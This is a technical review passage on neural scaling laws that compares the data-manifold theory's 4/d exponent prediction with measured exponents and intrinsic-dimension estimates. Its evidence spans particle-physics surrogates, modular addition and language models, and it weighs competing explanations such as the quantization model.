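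That conclusion fits poorly with the original theory, in which the manifold contains only the features relevant to the task. A network that only has to recognise broad groups could discard some features, which should lower d and raise the exponent. However, telling broad groups apart may still take nearly all the same features. Measuring d before and after the merger would help decide between these explanations.

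### Particle collisions, where the dimension is known

For image data, the true dimension and the structure of the target are both unknown, but in particle physics the dimension can be known. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict squared scattering amplitudes, which determine how likely a collision is to produce particles with given momenta. Exact calculations of these amplitudes can be slow, so physicists want fast approximations, called surrogates. For a collision with n outgoing particles, the amplitude depends on 3n − 4 independent variables, and the data have almost no noise.

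The team studied 11 processes. TwoNN recovered the known dimension fairly accurately from the last hidden layer of well-trained networks, with small errors for some of the higher-dimensional processes. The table compares 4/d with the dataset-size exponents of ordinary fully connected networks with at least 10,000 parameters.

| Outgoing particles | True dimension d | 4/d | Measured exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
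| 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.59–2.24 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.22–1.93 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.93–1.03 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.36 | 0.77–0.79 |

The exponent falls as the dimension rises and stays above 4/d for three or more outgoing particles. Bahl and colleagues take this as confirmation of the theory. The result supports the inequality α ≳ 4/d, but not the equality that the random-teacher experiments suggested. At d = 8 and d = 11, the exponents are about twice 4/d, so inferring the dimension from 4/α would give roughly half the true value. The true dimension is known, so an unreliable estimator can't explain this discrepancy.

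For a process with d = 8, Bahl and colleagues measured the exponent from two small training runs and correctly predicted that reaching a loss of 0.001 would take 17,000 examples. Using 4/d as the exponent instead gave 560,000, about 30 times too many.

They suggest that the exponents are higher because a network can capture some of the target's curvature around each training example, whereas the cell argument assumes a linear fit. This agrees with the theorems on very smooth functions, for which ReLU networks can have exponents above 4/d. The structure of the amplitude formulas may also raise the exponents, as it did for the physics formulas that Michaud and colleagues studied.

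Smoothness could also explain the low exponents for two outgoing particles. These amplitudes have sharp peaks where a particle leaves close to the direction of the beam, and a larger share of the data lies near the peaks when the dimension is low. Of the two processes in this group, the one with the stronger singularities had the smaller exponent, 1.59 to 1.74, below the supposed minimum of 2. Even at a fixed dimension of 5, exponents ranged from 1.22 to 1.93, so properties of the target other than its dimension matter.

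Most of these results concern the amount of data. For network size, which is what Sharma and Kaplan's law describes, Bahl and colleagues give exponents for only one process, with d = 5. The exponent was 0.60 with 100 training examples, 1.00 with 10,000 and 1.85 with 100,000. They attribute the first value, which is below 4/d = 0.8, to the lack of data. The exponent was still rising at the largest dataset for which they give a fit, so its value with unlimited data is unclear.

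### Modular addition, where there is no manifold

Some tasks have no dimension to measure. *Symmetry without a manifold* (Kam, Bessafi and Cadet, 2026) studies addition modulo a prime number p, which works like a clock with p hours, so 20 + 5 = 2 when p = 23. A known exact solution represents the p numbers as equally spaced points around a circle, or around several circles at once. These points are the whole set rather than a sample from a continuous surface, and each has the same arrangement of neighbours.

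The two nearest neighbours of each point are equally far away, so the distance ratio that TwoNN relies on is exactly 1 everywhere, and TwoNN has no variation to fit. When Kam and colleagues added a little noise to the points, TwoNN returned an estimate, but it was inversely proportional to the noise over a thirtyfold range. The same procedure on a continuous torus gave a stable value near 2. On a trained network with perfect test accuracy, TwoNN estimated a dimension of 68 for vectors with only 64 coordinates, which is impossible.

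Kam and colleagues trained two-layer networks for eight primes from 23 to 113 and found that the loss fell exponentially with width towards a floor, so it did not follow a power law either. The exponential accounted for 98% to 99.5% of the variation in the logarithm of the loss, compared with 86% to 91% for a power law with a floor. The strength of weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights, changed the rate of improvement by a factor of 47. Changing the prime altered the rate by only about 10%, provided there was enough training data.

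Sharma and Kaplan's theory assumes a target that varies smoothly over a continuous manifold, so these results don't refute it. They show that some learnable tasks fall outside the theory and that TwoNN can still produce a dimension estimate for them. Kam and colleagues also cite a direct contradiction of the theory. *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* found an exponent of 1 instead of the predicted 4 on a regression problem with one input. Together with the two-input teacher, whose exponent was also about 1, this suggests that trained networks may often have smaller exponents than the theory predicts for very low dimensions.

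As a safeguard, Kam and colleagues propose looking at the distribution of the distance ratios before fitting it. They also propose checking, much as Facco and colleagues did, that the estimate stays stable when the scale of measurement changes, for example by using more neighbours. The teacher–student estimate was reasonably stable, falling by about 10% between 2 and 128 neighbours. The CIFAR-10 estimate fell by 26%, which is a reason to doubt that a single dimension describes those activations.

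## Observation: what language models show

Sharma and Kaplan tested the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters. The implied dimension for language was 53. To measure the dimension separately, they fed the model 10,000 texts like those it had trained on and recorded the final-layer activations at the last token of each. TwoNN gave a dimension of 143, which fell only to 139 when they used 128 neighbours instead of two. Levina and Bickel's estimator gave lower values. Since both methods are unreliable at such high dimensions, Sharma and Kaplan claimed only that d is above 90.

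Sharma and Kaplan concluded that the bound α ≳ 4/d holds for language but the equality does not, though they admitted that finding α ≈ 4/d would have been more exciting. With d = 90, the bound requires an exponent of at least 0.044, and the measured one is 0.076. They suggested that special structure or superimposed manifolds might explain the gap, and allowed that the theory might be too simple. Manifolds could be superimposed because each Transformer layer adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it. They measured d in a model of only one size, so they did not check whether d stays constant as language models grow.

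The activations of the first attention layer had a dimension of 50 to 80, a range that includes the predicted 53. Sharma and Kaplan chose not to count this as a success. In a Transformer, the prediction at one position draws on activations at earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. A single vector contains everything that determines the prediction only after the last layer, so the dimension of an early layer measures something else. Their decision was right because, with a dozen layers to choose from, picking the one that matched would have made the test nearly impossible to fail.

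When Sharma and Kaplan used all 1,024 tokens of a single passage instead of one token from each of many texts, they measured a dimension of only about 7. Tokens in a passage share much of their context, so they are far from independent samples. Even so, Sharma and Kaplan took the contrast as a strong sign that the manifold looks different at different scales and may have no single dimension. That would be a serious problem for their formula, which uses a single dimension d.

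### The missing floor

Kaplan's study fitted no floor for language. Nine months later, in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers on images, video and mathematics problems and fitted a floor for each. The table shows the dimensions implied by some of their exponents.

| Data | Fitted floor | Exponent α | Implied dimension 4/α |
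|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.12 | 0.24 | 17 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.20 | 0.13 | 31 |
| Images, 64 × 64 pixels, compressed to 256 codes | 3.99 | 0.13 | 31 |
| Video, 16 frames compressed in the same way | 1.01 | 0.24 | 17 |
| Mathematics, problems harder than those in training | 0.28 | 0.16 | 25 |
| Language | none | 0.070 | 57 |

For the 8 × 8 images, ignoring the loss floor would greatly inflate the estimated dimension. At a billion parameters, the fitted reducible loss is only 0.02, on top of a floor of 3.12. The total loss is therefore nearly flat, with a local slope of about 0.0015. Using that slope as the exponent would imply a dimension of about 2,600 instead of 17.

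Henighan and colleagues did not measure the dimension of any of these datasets, so the conversions don't test the theory. Sharper images plausibly have more dimensions. It is more surprising that video has a lower implied dimension than single images compressed in the same way. The theory did not predict this result but can accommodate it, because earlier frames contain much of the information in the next one and leave fewer features to predict.

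For language, Henighan and colleagues could not obtain a meaningful estimate of the floor, even with data from the largest GPT-3 models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind study that introduced the Chinchilla model, fitted one as part of the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the floor and β is the exponent for dataset size, not the smoothness of a target. They found α ≈ 0.34, which implies a dimension of about 12. This makes the bound easier to satisfy but widens the gap between the implied dimension and GPT-2's measured one. The measured value was roughly two to three times the implied one, and it is now at least seven times as large.

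Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data behind the original fit from the published plots and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The reported error bars were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. But the corrected exponent was about 0.35, so the implied dimension hardly changed. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted the formula to Hoffmann's runs on another collection of web text, with α and β set equal, and found a shared exponent of 0.353.

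### Why the two language exponents differ

Much of the literature on why the Kaplan and Hoffmann studies disagree concerns a different exponent, the one for how fast the best model size grows with the computing budget. Kaplan's team had put it at 0.73, while Hoffmann's results implied about 0.5. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced the gap to Kaplan's team using small models and leaving embedding parameters out of their size. They used Hoffmann's formula to simulate 20 models in Kaplan's size range, counted parameters Kaplan's way, and recovered an exponent close to 0.73. Other work, which Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Skaling*, points to how computation in the last layer is counted, the learning-rate warm-up and the tuning of the optimiser.

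The way of counting parameters and the missing floor can also together explain most of the difference between the exponents 0.076 and 0.34. In models of a fixed shape, embedding parameters grow only as the cube root of non-embedding parameters, so they dominate small models. Pearce and Song estimate that a model with 1,000 non-embedding parameters has about 476,000 parameters in total.

If the true loss follows Muennighoff and colleagues' curve with unlimited data and is plotted against the non-embedding parameter count on logarithmic axes, the slope stays between about 0.08 and 0.10 from a thousand to 100 million parameters. It then falls to about 0.05 at a billion. The slope averages 0.083 over Kaplan's whole range, even though the curve's exponent is 0.353. The two studies used different text, so this calculation shows only that the two exponents are compatible. But it makes the implied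 dimension of 53 look like a product of the fitting method rather than a property of language.

The exponent with a floor is also uncertain. Videau and colleagues argue that Hoffmann's formula is wrong to treat the effects of model size and data as independent. They raise the two reducible terms together to a power k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

With unlimited data, the exponent for model size is then αk. They fitted both formulas to two sets of training runs, Farseer (models with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters) and their own SK-Grid (134 million to 4.9 billion). The table lists the resulting dimensions.

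| Training runs and formula | Fitted floor | Exponent for model size | Implied dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, Hoffmann's formula | 0.45 | 0.27 | 15 |
| Farseer, with k | 0.03 | 0.13 | 30 |
| SK-Grid, Hoffmann's formula | 1.75 | 0.34 | 12 |
| SK-Grid, with k | 1.14 | 0.23 | 18 |

The formula with k predicted better for SK-Grid models larger than any in the fit and trained on more data, reducing the average error from 5.2% to 0.7%. On Hoffmann's original runs, however, the two formulas do about equally well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that Hoffmann's formula predicts poorly when fitted to small runs and tested on runs with up to 50 times as much computation.

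A lower floor goes with a smaller exponent, which matters for the manifold theory because it raises the implied dimension, 4/α. None of the runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so Videau and colleagues conclude that the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is reducible. On the Farseer runs, this ambiguity alone doubles the implied dimension. Until someone can measure the floor, 4/α for language could be anywhere from about 10 to 30, so a match with any measured d in that range would be weak evidence for the theory.

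### A second measurement of the dimension

In *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024), Havrilla and Liao extended the theory to Transformers and found a much lower dimension for text. They proved that a Transformer can approximate a function of bounded slope on a d-dimensional manifold with a squared error that falls as N^(−2/d). The exponent is 2/d rather than 4/d because they assume less smoothness. For a network trained on D examples, they proved a bound of D^(−2/(2+d)), up to logarithmic factors.

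To estimate d, they took 32 random tokens from each document, recorded their final-layer vectors in a model with 125 million parameters, and applied Levina and Bickel's estimator with 20 neighbours. For OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, d was about 15.6. The estimate depended somewhat on the model. For the Pile, another text collection, it rose from 15.6 in a model with 410 million parameters to 20 in one with about 12 billion.

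This is far below Sharma and Kaplan's figure, and the choice of estimator can't explain the difference. They also tried Levina and Bickel's method, with 100 neighbours, which should have given a lower result than 20 neighbours would. The choice of tokens is a more likely cause, because taking several tokens from each document may bring in some of the low-dimensional structure that Sharma and Kaplan saw within a single passage. Two reasonable procedures applied to the final layers of similar models therefore gave dimensions that differ by a factor of at least five.

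Havrilla and Liao compared their predictions with the exponents of GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of openly available language models. For GPT-2, a dimension of 15.6 gives a predicted exponent of 2/15.6, or 0.13. This is well above the measured 0.076, although they write that the predicted exponents are too low. The causes they suggest for the mismatch, under-trained large models and the entropy of text, would also make the measured exponent too small. A dimension of 15.6 is even harder to reconcile with Sharma and Kaplan's bound, which would require an exponent of at least 0.26.

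The comparison looks better with Hoffmann's exponent, which is above that minimum and implies a dimension of 12, not far from 15.6. This is the closest the 4/d formula has come to working for language, but the comparison combines an exponent and a dimension from different models and text. It also depends on accepting Havrilla and Liao's measurement over Sharma and Kaplan's.

Havrilla and Liao had more success with dataset size. They trained models on OpenWebText, database code and TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic children's stories, varying the amount of data by three orders of magnitude. The predicted exponents were within 0.02 of the measured ones, and TinyStories had the lowest dimension and the largest exponent. However, all three measured exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, so guessing 0.125 every time would have been almost as accurate. The fits also did not include a term for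 a floor on the loss.

Miñoza, Legara and Monterola (2026) also arrive at 2/d in *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning*, but by a different argument. They show that a certain type of network layer exactly encodes the solution of a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, a differential equation from mechanics. Each neuron corresponds to a point in the input space, and the spacing of these points limits the solution's accuracy.

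They define d as the dimension of the region that contains the data, but they calculate 2/α from published exponents instead of measuring d. This gives 26.3 for Kaplan's language models, 5.7 for Hoffmann's, 8.3 for video and 5.3 for mathematics. These numbers cannot confirm the theory, because the calculation assumes that the theory is true. By their inequality, 2/α is also only a lower limit on d. The low value for mathematics, which they attribute to its structure, comes from an exponent of 0.38. Henighan and colleagues list 0.16 in their summary, for problems harder than those in training, which would give 12.5, higher than the value for video.

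### Power laws without a manifold

A power law alone is weak evidence for the manifold theory, because other mechanisms produce one too. Michaud, Liu and colleagues propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that a network learns discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, starting with the most useful. Suppose the k-th quantum is needed in a share of cases proportional to 1/k^(1+α). A network that has learned the first n quanta still lacks the rarer ones, whose combined share is proportional to n^(−α). If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α).

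They demonstrated this on an artificial task made of many separate puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. The network learned each puzzle abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly. In Pythia models, the loss on some tokens also dropped suddenly at a particular model size, and on others it declined gradually. They found groups of tokens that seemed to depend on the same skill, such as continuing a numbered list, but could not measure the frequencies of these skills precisely enough to predict the exponent.

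A defender of the manifold theory can answer that the quanta model explains a power law in the loss by assuming one in the data. The frequencies of quanta are also at least as hard to measure as d. Henighan and colleagues found that the loss on individual images scales in the same way as the average, as one would expect if a larger network resolves the whole manifold more finely. But an image has many tokens and could draw on many quanta, so the steps might average out even in the loss on a single image.

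The two theories also predict different data exponents. If a network must see a quantum a certain number of times to learn it, the quanta model gives α/(1+α), where α is the exponent for model size. Bahri and colleagues expect the data exponent to equal α. For Hoffmann's α of 0.34, the quanta model predicts 0.25, and Hoffmann measured 0.28. Besiroglu's corrected fit gives about 0.37, which is closer to equality. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also describes the two exponents as approximately equal, which is why the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale. But this evidence can't decide between the theories, because Havrilla and Liao's version of the manifold theory also predicts α/(1+α).

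The manifold and quanta accounts may both be right, for different data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives both from percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly linked points form clusters. In one regime, the data form many separate clusters that act like quanta, with sizes that follow a power law. In the other, a single cluster dominates and acts like a manifold. Brill tested the model only on simulated data, so it is still unclear which regime describes language. GPT-2's activations, which have about 7 dimensions within a passage and more than 90 across passages, could fit a mixture of the two.

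Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) challenge the account more directly by predicting the data exponent from statistics of the text itself. The correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows, roughly as n^(−b). With D tokens of training data, random noise in the measured correlations is of order D^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2b)). Longer context makes the next token easier to predict, and the gap between the remaining uncertainty and its floor shrinks as n^(−g). Together, these relations imply that the reducible loss falls as D^(−g/(2b)). The formula has no free parameters, and its predictions closely matched the exponents of models trained on TinyStories and on Wikipedia text.

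This is stronger evidence than the manifold theory has for language, since b and g can be measured without training a network. But the manifold theory has a wider scope. Cagnetta's formula does not cover model size, the subject of Sharma and Kaplan's law, and it does not apply to image classifiers or the teacher–student experiments. The two accounts could be compatible if the distance over which a model can use context determines how many features it must track. Showing this would require deriving d from b and g.

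In *On the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) removed both the manifold and the power law from the data. They trained Transformers to predict random walks on random graphs, in which each token is a node and the next token is one of its neighbours. The loss still followed power laws, although such a graph has no obvious smooth surface on which nearby points behave alike. One possible reply is that the network creates its own geometry when it represents the nodes as vectors. Testing this would require measuring d independently, and TwoNN's failure on modular addition is a reason to be careful with such measurements. A simpler reply is that different data can produce power laws for different reasons, but then the power law in language models' loss is no longer evidence of a manifold.

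A stronger universality hypothesis, proposed in 2026, is that scaling exponents do not depend on the details of the data at all. This is compatible with the similar exponents that Havrilla and Liao found for three kinds of text, and with Henighan and colleagues' finding that the best model size grows with computation at nearly the same rate in every domain. But Henighan and colleagues' exponents for the loss itself ranged from 0.13 to 0.24 among the datasets with a fitted floor, and in the teacher–student experiments the exponent changed severalfold when only the number of inputs changed. Bahri and colleagues suggest a weaker form of universality, in which exponents depend on the data only through a few large-scale properties, such as the intrinsic dimension.
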